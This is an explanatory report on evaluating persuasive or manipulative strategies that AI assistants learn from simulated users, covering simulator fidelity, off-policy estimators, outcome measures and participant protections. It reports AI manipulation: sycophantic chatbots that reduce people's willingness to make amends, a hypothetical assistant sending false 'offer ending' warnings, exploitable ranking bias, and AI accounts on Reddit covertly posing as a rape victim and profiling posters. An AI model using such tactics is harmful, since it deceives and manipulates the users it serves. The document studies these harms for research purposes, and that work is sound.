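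### Comparisons over whole conversations

Two large studies ran the same conversations with people and with simulated users. Their results indicate that a lot can go wrong even when a simulator looks reasonable overall.

Zhou and colleagues compared their 451 participants with 31 simulators on the same 165 customer-service tasks. They scored each simulator from 0 to 100 on how closely it matched the participants, averaging six measures: how users wrote, shared information, asked for clarification and reacted to problems, how often the agent succeeded, and how users rated the agent. The best simulator scored 76.0, while groups of participants compared with one another in the same way scored 92.7.

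The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. With four models trained specifically to imitate users, it succeeded less often than with people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the models' difficulty in following the task instructions. A simulator could therefore match the human success rate because its excessive cooperation and its mistakes in following instructions offset each other.

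A high score for reactions to problems would not show how simulated users respond to an agent's mistakes, because the researchers counted angry words and changes of approach across all of a customer's messages, including those that did not follow a mistake. When they gave a simulator a prompt based on their findings, some behaviours became more realistic, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

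*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had 530 people from 52 countries talk to four chatbots and rank them. GPT-4o, an older model, then played each participant using their profile. In one version it held its own conversations, and in the other it ranked the chatbots after reading the participant's conversations.

Across the whole group, the simulated estimates of the chatbots' popularity correlated with the human estimates at 0.98 when GPT-4o held its own conversations and 0.99 when it read the participant's. These correlations rest on only four chatbots, and the version that read the participant's conversations put the top two in the wrong order.

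Individual rankings matched much less well. Kendall's τ measures agreement between two rankings and is 1 for identical rankings and 0 on average for random ones. GPT-4o's rankings agreed with the matching participant's at τ = 0.22 when it read that person's conversations and 0.11 when it had its own conversations instead. Participants' rankings agreed with their own numerical ratings at 0.57, which is a rough ceiling for a simulator.

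A large order bias also averaged out in the group result because the researchers had randomised the order of the chatbots. When GPT-4o held its own conversations, it ranked the chatbot listed first as the best 44.9% of the time and the one listed last 7.2% of the time. For people, the figures were 24.1% and 28.6%. A learned policy that controls the order of its options could exploit this bias by listing its preferred option first, which would have little effect on people.

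The chatbot also responded differently to flattery from real and simulated users. It tended to be more flattering in its next reply after a real user became more flattering, but less flattering after a simulated user made the same change. A strategy that builds up over many turns may therefore develop differently with people than in simulation, even if each simulated reply looks plausible.

### What passing the checks permits

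Passing this check is a reason to move on to the next test. To avoid reading too much into a pass, the researcher should state in advance which response the strategy depends on and how far real and simulated users may differ on it. For the sales assistant, that response could be the change in customers' interest after a pitch, but not overall politeness or message length.

The simulated participants in Li and Ji's study of climate interventions acted on their beliefs more consistently than real people did. Belief and action correlated at 0.11 among people and 0.39 in the simulated data, rising to 0.75 under one prompt. So even if a simulated user's beliefs change realistically, its actions may not match what people would do.

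A pass also applies only to situations like those in the records. A learned policy may apply pressure at moments when the old policy never did, and the old conversations can't be used to check the simulated users' replies at those moments. Reweighting the records towards the new policy's choices helps only if the old policy sometimes made the same choices. A company with results from past A/B tests can also check whether its simulated users reproduce the measured effects, which is a more direct test than comparing replies.

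Simulators that pass this check can reduce the work needed from human participants. Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulators to compare many agents, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain. Researchers should report whether the agents rank the same with people as with simulators. For influence strategies, the smaller set should include moments when the policy applies pressure, since errors matter most then.

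## Estimating a strategy's effect from logged interactions

Researchers can use records of past interactions to check a simulated user's replies one at a time. They can also apply off-policy evaluation to these records to estimate how often people would click, buy or give a high rating under a new policy. As with screening, the records help only where the logging policy sometimes did what the new policy would do, and influence strategies often don't meet this condition.

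### Four estimators

Suppose a shopping assistant warns some customers that an offer is about to end, even when it isn't. The logging policy sent the warning to a random 10% of customers, and a learned policy would send it to a random half. The logs cover 1,000 customers:

| Message | Customers | Bought the premium plan | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| No warning | 900 | 180 | 20% |

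Overall, 21% of customers bought the plan. Under the learned policy, half the customers would buy at a 30% rate and half at a 20% rate, so a good estimator should give 25%. Real logs require a more general formula because the chance of each action usually varies from customer to customer.

Each of the *n* records contains the information the system had about the customer (*x*), the action it took (*a*) and the outcome (*r*), which here is 1 for a purchase and 0 otherwise. The logging policy takes action *a* with probability *p*₀(*a*|*x*), and the learned policy with probability *p*₁(*a*|*x*). The formulas below follow *Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline* (Saito, Matsutani and colleagues, 2020) and *Offline A/B testing for Recommender Systems* (Gilotte, Calauzènes and colleagues, 2018).

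The direct method fits a model *q*(*x*, *a*) that predicts the outcome of each action, then averages its predictions over the actions the learned policy would take:

*V* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ Σₐ *p*₁(*a*|*x*ᵢ) · *q*(*x*ᵢ, *a*)

It relies on the model predicting well for all of those actions, including ones that are rare in the logs. A model that didn't account for the warning would predict 21% for every policy. Saito and colleagues note that it is hard to tell from the data how wrong the model is.

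The direct method is a simulated user fitted to logs. Jiang, Dai and colleagues (2021) point out in *Towards Automatic Evaluation of Dialog Systems* that, for conversations, it amounts to running the new system against a learned model of a person, and that the model's errors build up from turn to turn. The method is therefore a poor check on a policy trained against a fitted simulated user. If both models were fitted to the same logs, they may well share the same artifact.

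Inverse propensity weighting needs no model of the customer. It gives each record a weight, *w* = *p*₁(*a*|*x*) / *p*₀(*a*|*x*), so that actions the learned policy would take more often count for more:

*V* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*r*ᵢ

In the example, customers who got the warning have a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5 and the others 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56. The estimate is (5 × 30 + 0.56 × 180)/1,000, or 25%. This estimator is right on average if the researcher knows the logging probabilities and the logging policy had some chance of taking every action the learned policy might take. The second assumption is called overlap. When overlap is weak, a few records get very large weights and the estimate varies widely with their outcomes.

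Self-normalised weighting divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records:

*V* = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*r*ᵢ / Σᵢ *w*ᵢ

This formula corrects for chance imbalances in the logs. If only 80 of the 1,000 customers had happened to get the warning, with the same purchase rates, the previous formula would give 22.2% and this one 24.4%. It makes the same two assumptions and adds a small bias that shrinks as the logs grow. Its estimate is still unreliable when a handful of records have nearly all the weight.

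The doubly robust estimator starts from the direct method and uses weighted records to correct the model's errors:

*V* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ [*q*(*x*ᵢ, *p*₁) + *w*ᵢ(*r*ᵢ − *q*(*x*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ))]

Here *q*(*x*ᵢ, *p*₁) is the model's prediction averaged over the learned policy's actions. With the model that predicts 21% for everyone, the correction adds 4 points and the estimate is again 25%. With enough data, the estimator is accurate if either the model or the weights are right, and it fails if both are wrong. The estimate can still be very noisy. Gilotte and colleagues observe that when only about one recommendation in a thousand gets a click, even a good model can hardly predict individual clicks, so it does little to reduce the noise.

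Researchers can estimate an effect, meaning the difference in outcomes between two policies, directly by putting the difference between the policies' probabilities in the numerator of the weight. Comparing the learned policy with the old one gives weights of (0.5 − 0.1)/0.1 = 4 for customers who got the warning and −0.44 for the rest, and an estimated effect of 4 percentage points. Jeunen (2026) explains in *Accelerating A/B-Tests with Counterfactual Estimation* that this weight is zero where both policies would do the same thing, which removes outcomes that would add noise but no information about the difference.

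### Effective sample size and the five-turn problem

A researcher can check for thin overlap before looking at any outcomes. The effective sample size is roughly the number of equally weighted records that would give an equally precise estimate:

*n*ₑ = (Σᵢ *w*ᵢ)² / Σᵢ *w*ᵢ²

If one of ten customers in the example above got the warning, that customer's record has a weight of 5 and the other nine have weights of 0.56 each. The weights add up to 10 and their squares add up to 27.8, so the effective sample size is 10²/27.8 = 3.6. It is far below ten because one record has half the total weight.

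This problem is far worse for whole conversations, because a conversation's weight is the product of the weights of its turns. Suppose the logging policy used a tactic on 10% of turns, chosen independently, and the learned policy uses it on every turn of a five-turn conversation. A logged conversation matches the learned policy with probability 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. A million logged conversations would contain about ten matches, each with a weight of 100,000, and the rest would have a weight of zero, so the effective sample size would be about ten. If three of those ten customers bought the plan, the 95% confidence interval for the purchase rate would run from about 7% to 65%. Collecting 400 matches would take about 40 million conversations.

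A common remedy is to cap the weights. In this example, a cap of 100 would reduce the estimated purchase rate from 30% to 0.03%, because each matching conversation would count for a thousandth of what it should. Self-normalising would restore the 30% estimate here, but only because no other conversation has any weight. In one of the live tests that Gilotte and colleagues examined, the cap had to be below 10² to keep the noise acceptable, but above 10²³ to guarantee an acceptably small bias.

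Another remedy is to evaluate each turn separately, which avoids multiplying the weights. But this credits an action only with the response that immediately follows it. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, showing the right-wing articles lost the recommender clicks at first but gained it clicks many turns later. In a turn-by-turn estimate, showing them would look like a mistake, and the strategy would go undetected.

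### Why influence strategies are a hard case

Jeunen notes that most new versions of a recommender differ only slightly from the old one, so the two often choose the same item. But a strategy found in simulation can be very different from anything the service has done. Few production systems would have shown a left-leaning reader seven right-wing articles in a row, for example, and if the logs contain no such sequences, no weighting can recover their effect.

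Earlier systems may have chosen tactics for reasons that the logs don't record. Suppose the warning has no effect. Half of customers arrive ready to buy, and 50% of them do, compared with 10% of the rest. The old assistant sent the warning to 18% of the ready customers and 2% of the others, because it reacted to how long they had lingered at the checkout. Then 46% of customers who got the warning would buy, compared with 28% of those who did not. If the logs leave out the lingering time, all four estimators will predict that about 46% of customers would buy under a policy that always sends the warning, when the truth is 30%. The doubly robust estimator fails too, because the missing variable biases both its model and its weights.

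Even when the logs contain the relevant variables, researchers may not know the logging probabilities and have to estimate them. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) tested the effect of using estimated probabilities in a controlled benchmark. The error of inverse propensity weighting became 1.9 to 4.9 times as large, while the error of the doubly robust estimator hardly changed because its outcome model corrected for the mistakes in the probabilities.

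The benchmark also tested whether effective sample size could flag unreliable estimates. With exact probabilities, it separated reliable from unreliable estimates fairly well, scoring 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. With a crude estimate that gave everyone the same probability, it scored 0.05, because larger effective sample sizes almost always went with less reliable estimates. The typical error was 0.037 in the quarter of cases with the lowest effective sample sizes and 0.349 in the quarter with the highest. A large effective sample size is therefore a sign of a reliable estimate only if the probabilities used to calculate it are sound.

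The other difficulty is measuring the outcome. Logs record that a customer bought the plan, but rarely whether they believed the offer was ending or later regretted the purchase. Cancellations and refunds are rough substitutes if the logs cover a long enough period. Looking at several outcomes also helps. *Deep-learning Causal Retrieval Optimization for Efficient e-commerce Distribution in Pinterest* (Hou, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that indiscriminately showing shopping content increased visits to merchants' pages but reduced saving and social activity, which an estimate based on shopping alone would have missed.

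### Conversations in free text

Inverse propensity weighting requires the probability that the old system would have written the same message. Two chatbot policies that compose their own text will almost never produce the same paragraph, so the weights are useless. The usual workaround is to assign each turn to one of a few categories and treat the category as the action.

Ozolcer and Bae (2025), in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, did this for a health-coaching chatbot that seven students used. They classified each turn as one of eight actions, based on which tool the chatbot used, if any (web search, running code or email), and whether its reply was concise or detailed. They estimated the logging probabilities with a fitted model and capped the weights at 50.

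Ozolcer and Bae scored policies by combining users' ratings with how well the tools worked. They estimated a score of 0.304 for always using a tool and 0.044 for never using one, but the confidence intervals overlap (0.001 to 0.524 and −0.045 to 0.198). Always using a tool also appeared to sharply reduce satisfaction among users with low health literacy and high self-confidence. But the study divided seven users into four such groups, so that result may describe only one or two people. Users rated 80% of turns, so Ozolcer and Bae also had to model who left ratings. They evaluated turns one at a time, do not claim to estimate a policy's value over a long conversation, and did not check the estimates against a live run.

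Coding assumes that messages in the same category have the same effect. This is plausible for Ozolcer and Bae's chatbot because the same language model writes the text under every policy. It is much less plausible for a policy trained on simulated users. The old assistant might flatter by saying "Great question!", while the learned policy might praise a customer's judgement just before recommending the expensive plan. Both turns would be labelled "flattery", but the effect of the first is weak evidence about the effect of the second. Finer categories would separate them but leave fewer matching records.

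Some methods avoid categories. *OTROPE* (2026) matches a new model's responses to similar logged responses that already have scores, without needing the probability of either. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) learns a model of the environment from logs and runs the new agent inside it, which is a version of the direct method. Jiang and colleagues' ENIGMA estimates how much more often each stretch of conversation would occur under the new policy than in the logs, using a pretrained language model to identify messages that are similar but worded differently. All three still depend on the logs containing something comparable to what the new policy would write.

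### How estimates compare with live results

The cleanest test is to run two policies live and use the logs of one to predict the results of the other. Saito and colleagues did this on ZOZOTOWN, a Japanese fashion site. For seven days, the site assigned each recommendation either to a random policy or to one that favoured items with good click records. In the campaign covering all items, people clicked on 0.35% of the random policy's recommendations and 0.50% of the other policy's.

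The table shows the typical error, in percentage points, when the second policy's logs were the basis for predicting the random policy's click rate in that campaign:

| Estimator | 10,000 records | 300,000 records |
|---|---|---|
| Direct method | 0.080 | 0.103 |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 0.190 | 0.049 |
| Self-normalised weighting | 0.164 | 0.051 |
| Doubly robust | 0.120 | 0.048 |
| Doubly robust with shrunken weights | 0.077 | 0.032 |

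With 300,000 records, the direct method's typical error was still about two-thirds of the real difference between the policies, while the best estimator's was about a fifth. More data did not help the direct method because its model was wrong. In the separate men's and women's campaigns, the direct method was the most accurate with 10,000 records, but every estimator's error exceeded the real difference of 0.16 points. The conditions favoured weighting, since the researchers knew the logging probabilities and each estimate concerned a single recommendation.

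Gilotte and colleagues estimated the results of 39 past A/B tests of a commercial recommender from the control group's logs alone. They left out uncapped estimators because the confidence intervals would have been too wide to support any decision. Estimates from simple capping had a correlation of −0.15 with the live results and missed 64% of the real improvements. Their best method, which compensates for the capped weight separately in each context, reached a correlation of 0.49 and missed 16%. Of the improvements it predicted, 56% were real.

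Capping discounts the outcomes of actions that the new policy takes much more often than the old one. For a learned influence strategy, those are the influential actions, so a capped estimate will tend to understate the strategy's effect.

Randomised logs give better results. Netflix picks promotional images at random on a small share of its traffic and records the exact probability of each choice. Kong, Abbasi and colleagues (2026), in *Multimedia Asset Personalization via Multimodal Embeddings at Netflix*, used these logs to evaluate three new versions of the system that picks images, then ran all three live for at least four weeks. The version that combined two changes did best in the log-based estimates, with gains of 1.1% to 5.7% on three of the five display formats. It was also the only version with a significant live gain, 0.127% on an overall measure of discovery. The other two had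 estimated gains of up to 2.2% on some formats but no clear effect live. The sizes of the estimated and live gains are not comparable because the live measure covers all formats together.

Hou and colleagues report very close agreement between estimates and live results for a rule that decides when Pinterest shows shopping content. Their logs came from users to whom the system showed this content at random with 50% probability, so no weight could exceed 2. Some of the quantities they forecast, such as how often the rule would show shopping content, also depend little on how people react.

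Jiang and colleagues had 20 people book flights with 24 chatbots, collecting 100 conversations per chatbot. They then used ENIGMA to estimate each chatbot's scores from the logs of the other 23. These estimates correlated clearly more strongly with the human results than conversations with a simulated customer did, at 0.96 compared with 0.73. Among the better chatbots, the correlations were 0.89 and 0.37.

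However, the 24 chatbots were variations on one design, and Jiang and colleagues had deliberately collected logs from systems similar to the ones they evaluated. In a second experiment, on small talk, ENIGMA's correlation with human ratings fell from 0.97 to 0.65 when they removed the logs of the most similar chatbots. A chatbot that has learned a new influence strategy is closer to the case where those logs are missing, and it may differ from the logged chatbots much more. None of these comparisons measured changes in people's beliefs or preferences.

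### What a developer can conclude from logs

Logs can replace a trial when the old system chose among the relevant actions at random, recorded the probabilities and measured the outcome of interest. The warning in the shopping example meets these conditions if the claim is only about purchases. With 1,000 customers, the 95% confidence interval for the 4-point effect would run from about 0.3 to 7.7 points, and with 100,000 it would run from about 3.6 to 4.4.

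If the probabilities are estimates, or the logs come from systems that are only similar, the results are better suited to ranking candidate strategies. Companies commonly use such results to choose which changes to test live, although offline and live comparisons often correlate weakly or not at all, according to the textbook chapter *Recommender Systems* (2023). A developer looking for harmful influence should be more cautious about dropping candidates than one looking for profit. When the method is prone to missing real effects, a low estimate is weak evidence that a strategy is harmless.

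Logs provide no information about a strategy's effect when the old system never used the tactic, when unrecorded reasons determined its use, or when nobody recorded the outcome. An effective sample size of ten, as in the five-turn example, provides little more. If outcomes were recorded, the direct method will still produce an estimate in these cases, but that estimate will reflect the model's assumptions.

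A company could have its live system use the tactic at random, then estimate the tactic's effect from the new logs. This would expose customers to the tactic, so they would need the same protections as participants in any other trial.

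## Choosing outcomes, comparison groups and protections for participants

Researchers who test an influence strategy on people have to decide what to measure, what to compare the results with and how to protect participants from harm. These decisions affect one another. For example, participants who risk their own money give better evidence than those who fill in a questionnaire, but they can also lose that money.

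### Outcomes, from weakest to strongest

Stated agreement is the easiest outcome to collect, such as when a customer tells a shopping assistant that the premium plan sounds good or gives the conversation a high rating. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), a summary by anonymous researchers linked to the University of Zurich, describes an experiment that relied on this measure. The researchers secretly posted AI-written replies on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. They counted how often the original poster awarded a reply a "delta", the forum's mark for an argument that made the poster reconsider. A poster gives up nothing by awarding a delta, and the award doesn't show how far the poster's view moved or whether the change lasted.

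A stronger outcome is the change in a person's attitude. The researcher asks the same question before and after the conversation, such as how useful the plan would be on a scale from 0 to 100. A control group is still necessary, because people recruited for an extreme answer tend to give a milder one the second time, even if nothing has persuaded them. Costello, Pennycook and Rand used this kind of outcome in 2024 to test a chatbot that argued against conspiracy theories, and found that belief fell by 20% on average. The journal *Science* has since issued an expression of concern about the paper, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. The researchers had applied the screening criteria for participants inconsistently in the paper and the published analysis, though they say that their findings stand. Asking about attitudes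 before the conversation also hints at the purpose of the study, and participants who guess it can change their second answer to be helpful without giving anything up.

The researcher might give each participant $10 to keep or spend on the plan, so that agreeing costs them real money. This still doesn't show why participants chose as they did, and people may spend money they have just received more freely than their savings.

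Later behaviour shows whether the effect lasted. The researcher could check after a month whether customers have used the plan, cancelled it or asked for a refund. But other events during that month make a difference between groups harder to detect, and some participants will not respond to the follow-up. A customer may also keep a plan only because they forgot to cancel it.

The last outcome is the participant's own view after disclosure. The researcher explains what the assistant learned to do, asks whether the participant stands by the choice, and offers to reverse it. Suppose 46 of 100 customers buy the plan from an assistant using the learned policy, and 8 of them cancel after the explanation. In the control group, 41 of 100 buy it from a neutral assistant, and 3 cancel. Both groups end up with 38 buyers, so the effect disappears once people know about it. The control group needs the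 same explanation, or the comparison will mix the effect of the policy with the effect of the explanation.

Participants' reactions to disclosure come closest to showing whether the influence served them, but some people will defend a choice because they have already made it, and others will cancel because they resent the experiment. Disclosure therefore works best alongside a measure of behaviour.

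### High ratings for a harmful conversation

Ratings are an especially poor test of a model trained to earn them, like Williams and colleagues' chatbot. If real people also rate such a chatbot highly, that confirms it can earn their approval, but not that it helps them.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured ratings and other outcomes in the same people. It reports three preregistered experiments, with 2,405 participants in the US, on sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter users and agree with them excessively. In two, participants imagined being someone in a dispute taken from a Reddit forum, whose readers had judged that person to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either approved or disapproved of that person's actions. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives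 over eight rounds of chat with a model that took one of these two stances.

The table shows the estimated effect of approval compared with disapproval, in points on a seven-point scale. The first experiment also varied the tone of the reply, and the second varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it.

| Measure | Imagined dispute, tone varied | Imagined dispute, stated author varied | Own conflict, live chat |
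|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning for advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants preferred the sycophantic model's replies, which made them less willing to repair the relationship, and often called the model "objective" or "fair". When they wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approving ones. A developer who looked only at the ratings would have chosen the sycophantic model.

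The case that approval served people badly is strongest for the imagined disputes, because outside readers had already judged the person to be at fault. Nobody had judged the real conflicts this way, and some participants may have been right not to apologise. The experiments also measured intentions and messages, so they don't show whether anyone later repaired a relationship.

### What to compare the policy with

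Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral condition, because participants often took "neutral" replies as approval. They therefore cannot tell how much of the difference in confidence came from approval raising it and how much from disapproval lowering it.

Different comparison conditions support different claims. In the shopping example, 46% of customers buy the plan under the learned policy. The table gives invented figures for four comparison conditions and shows what the difference from 46% would mean in each case.

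| Comparison condition | Share who buy | Gap | Claim that the gap supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interaction | 36% | 10 points | Offering customers this assistant raises sales, for whatever reason |
| Active control: a chat of equal length about delivery times | 39% | 7 points | The attempt to influence customers raises sales, beyond the effect of having a chat |
| The same system before training | 41% | 5 points | Training on simulated users made the assistant more influential |
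| Static text with the same arguments | 43% | 3 points | Presenting the arguments in conversation adds to their effect |

To show that training taught the system an influence strategy, a study has to compare the trained system with the system before this training. A 10-point gap over no interaction could arise even if training had changed nothing. That earlier version is also convenient for calculating a transfer ratio, because it can talk to both simulated users and people. Static text, such as the flip cards Akbulut and colleagues used, is a demanding comparison if it is well written.

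An active control has to match the learned policy in everything except the attempt to influence. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reports an experiment that hid some emotional posts from Facebook users' news feeds to see whether the users' own posts would change. Because 46.8% of all posts contained a positive word and 22.4% a negative one, hiding a tenth of the positive posts removed 4.68% of the feed, while hiding a tenth of the negative posts removed 2.24%. The researchers therefore gave each treatment its own control group, which lost the same share of posts at random. With a single unaltered control group, they could not have separated the effect of less emotion from the effect of fewer posts.

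Random assignment has to include the comparison condition. The Zurich researchers randomly assigned posts on r/ChangeMyView to three kinds of AI reply. Posters awarded deltas to 18% of replies tailored to their personal profile, 17% of generic replies and 9% of replies in the forum's usual style. The researchers compared these rates with 3% for human comments, but neither the posts that received human comments nor the people who wrote them were chosen at random. The software also drafted 16 versions of each AI reply and posted only the one that another language model judged best, whereas the human baseline included careless comments. The researchers report that the gap remained after they adjusted for how quickly each comment appeared, but the comparison still doesn't show how a person who took equal care would have done on the same posts.

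### Participants with something of their own to lose

Many studies give participants a role, such as a reluctant customer. These participants have no reluctance of their own for the assistant to overcome. They may give in because they think such a customer would, or because the instructions hinted that they should. Role-play is adequate for testing whether an assistant can complete a booking, but an influence experiment needs people whose own choices or beliefs can change.

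In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, approval raised people's belief that they were right by 1.55 to 2.07 points in an imagined dispute, but by 1.03 points in a conflict of their own. People may be easier to sway when they have no stake in the situation. However, the experiments also differed in other ways. The imagined disputes involved a person whom readers had blamed, and participants read a single reply instead of holding a conversation.

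Several changes to the design can give participants a stake:

- Own opinions. Participants choose a topic on which they already hold a view, and the researcher records that view first. For a fair transfer ratio, the simulated users should start from the same recorded views.
- Own money. Participants keep whatever they do not spend, and they receive what they buy. Money they earned in an earlier task is probably better than a gift.
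- Freedom to leave. Participants can end the conversation at any time without losing pay. If leaving early would also save them time, the researcher can fill the remaining minutes with an unrelated task.

Results are more realistic when participants risk real money, but participants can then suffer real harm. The amounts should therefore be small, and the researcher should be able to refund them.

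### Leaving as an outcome

Real customers can end a conversation that annoys them. Chen's simulated parents often stayed interested where real ones brushed the sales agent off. A study that makes everyone stay to the end would reproduce that error with human participants. Researchers should record who leaves, when, and what the assistant had just said. If twice as many people leave under the learned policy as under the comparison, researchers should report that difference as a result.

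Ignoring people who leave a conversation early can reverse a result. Suppose a neutral assistant and a pushy one are each assigned 100 customers. In each group, 50 customers are receptive and have a 60% chance of buying a plan, and 50 are wary and have a 20% chance. The neutral assistant sells 40 plans. The pushy assistant changes nobody's mind but drives away 30 of the wary customers before they reach the offer, so it sells 34 plans to the remaining 70. Among customers who finished the conversation, the pushy assistant's purchase rate is 49%, 9 points higher than the neutral assistant's 40%. Among all customers assigned to it, the rate is 34%, 6 points lower than the neutral assistant's.

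The remedy is to analyse everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to, whether or not they finished. This is simple for purchases, because someone who left did not buy, but harder for beliefs. If the outcome had been whether customers thought the plan was good value, the researcher would not know what the 30 who left thought. The true share who thought so could be anywhere from 34% to 64%, and the effect anywhere from −6 to +24 points. Paying people to answer a short question as they leave can narrow that range. It also helps to assign people to groups as late as possible, after the consent form and the opening questions, so that departures before that point cannot differ between groups.

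Both well-known field experiments in this area had missing participants. The Zurich team commented on 1,061 posts but discarded those that were later deleted, leaving 478. If posters who disliked a reply were more likely to delete their post, the replies would seem more persuasive than they were. Counting every deleted post as a failure would cut the success rate for tailored replies from 18% to about 8%, assuming all three groups lost posts equally. The human rate would need the same correction for a fair comparison.

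Kramer and colleagues analysed only people who had posted at least once during the experiment, about 155,000 in each group. Hiding positive posts reduced the number of words people wrote by 3.3%, but lowered the share of positive words in their posts by only 0.1 percentage points. Minor differences in who posts could produce an effect this small. For example, if people's posts contained 5% positive words on average, and the 1% of users with the most cheerful posts (say, 15% positive words) stopped posting, the average would fall by 0.1 points without anyone's mood changing.

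### Protecting participants

Telling people that an assistant will try to sell them something may put them on guard, so researchers often want to hide a study's purpose. Gillian Murphy and Ciara Greene, who study misinformation, say in Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* that researchers can, for example, describe a study of fake news as one about news consumption in general and reveal the rest afterwards. But participants should know from the outset that they are in a study, and they should explicitly consent to the use of their data. The bioethicist Samia Hurst says in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) that researchers must inform participants of potential risks, even low ones. An influence study can meet these conditions by telling participants that they will talk to an AI system, that it may give one-sided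 or inaccurate advice, and that the researchers will explain the full purpose at the end.

Researchers can usually disclose that the other party is an AI without spoiling the experiment. Participants in a study by Cheng and colleagues trusted a reply more when they were told a person had written it than when they thought it came from an AI, but the stated author made no significant difference to how much the reply's approval changed their judgement of the dispute.

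After the study, participants need a debriefing that explains the study's hidden purpose and corrects any false beliefs. If the assistant claimed that an offer was about to end, the researcher should say that this claim was false, because a general warning that some statements were inaccurate leaves people to guess which ones. The researcher can then repeat the opening questions to check that the correction worked. Participants should also be able to cancel purchases and withdraw their data.

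To study encouragement to drink or gamble safely, researchers could instead test an assistant that encourages people to pick one of two puzzles, or to give the researcher's money to one of two similar charities. People may be easier to persuade when little depends on the choice, so the result may overstate how well the same encouragement would work on a harmful urge. Cheng and colleagues also used everyday conflicts to limit risk in their experiments, although they had found that commercial models endorse deception and illegal acts too. They suggest that the real-world effects could be far more severe. A bad decision about deception or crime would do more harm than one about an everyday conflict, but their experiments do not show whether people would be as easy to sway.

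A study also needs rules for stopping early. It might start with 20 participants and pause for a review of the transcripts before recruiting more. It could also halt recruitment if anyone reports serious distress, or if complaints pass a fixed rate. Someone outside the research team should decide whether to resume. Online services can automate part of this. *Modeling Social Data Lecture 12 Causality and Experiments* describes a gradual ramp-up, in which few users get the new version at first, and an automatic abort that reduces the share of users who get it to zero.

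Screening questions can exclude people who are especially vulnerable to the strategy, such as people with a gambling problem from a study of spending. This protects them but narrows what the study can conclude. Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned to behave badly only with the 2% of simulated users who rewarded it for doing so. A study that excludes the people those users represent may find no effect without having tested the main danger. Exclusion also does not make the remaining participants safe, since Cheng and colleagues found that the effects of sycophancy persisted after they accounted for demographics, personality and attitudes to AI.

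### Facebook, 2014

Kramer and colleagues ran their experiment on 689,003 Facebook users for a week in January 2012. Depending on the experimental condition, each post containing a positive word or each post containing a negative word had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out when a user loaded the news feed. When the researchers hid positive posts, people's own posts contained slightly fewer positive words and slightly more negative ones. Hiding negative posts had the opposite effect. The changes were at most about one word in a thousand.

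Critics objected that users had consented only by accepting Facebook's terms of service, and that no independent body had properly reviewed the study. The paper had argued that accepting the terms amounted to informed consent. Cornell University, where one of the researchers worked, had decided that its review board had no jurisdiction because Facebook ran the experiment for internal purposes. Verma (2014), the journal's editor-in-chief, wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the US rules on research with human participants, but he was concerned that the study may not have fully respected the principles of informed consent and the freedom to opt out.

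TIME reported that Kramer apologised for how the paper described the research and for any anxiety it caused, and conceded that the benefits may not have justified that anxiety. He also defended the research question on the grounds that many people worried that friends' cheerful posts made users feel left out. Marketing Mag quoted him as saying that the effect was the smallest the study could detect and that the missing posts had remained visible on friends' own pages. Facebook's chief technology officer later said that the company should have done some things differently (Sethy, 2014, *Facebook Offers Apology Following News Feed Study Involving Cornell Professor*).

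Kramer's point about the size of the effect is weaker than it looks, because an average change of one word in a thousand could hide a larger effect on a few people, and nobody knew beforehand that the average would be small. Hallinan, Brubaker and Fiesler (2019) observe in *Unexpected expectations* that the backlash surprised the researchers, the journal and Facebook. Their surprise suggests that researchers should describe a planned study to people like the intended participants and ask whether they would object.

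Bit by Bit's *Replace, Refine, and Reduce*, part of a textbook on digital research, uses Facebook's emotional contagion experiment to show how such studies could do less harm. Researchers could replace the experiment with a natural one. Coviello and colleagues, for example, used rain in friends' cities, which makes their posts gloomier without directly affecting the user's own mood. Researchers could refine the treatment by promoting some posts instead of hiding others, so that nobody misses important news. They could also reduce the number of participants by comparing each person's posts with their own earlier ones, which might have halved the necessary sample and spared about 350,000 people.

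The controversy may also have made later experiments harder to scrutinise. Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion* reports that the controversy may have encouraged Facebook to set up an ethical review process, but that some observers think companies stopped discussing such experiments in public.

### Reddit, 2025

The Zurich researchers ran their experiment on r/ChangeMyView from November 2024 to March 2025, and the forum's moderators made it public in April. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the AI accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. A language model also inferred each poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their past comments to tailor some of the replies. The tailored replies did barely better than the generic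 ones, so the profiling intruded on people's privacy for little apparent gain.

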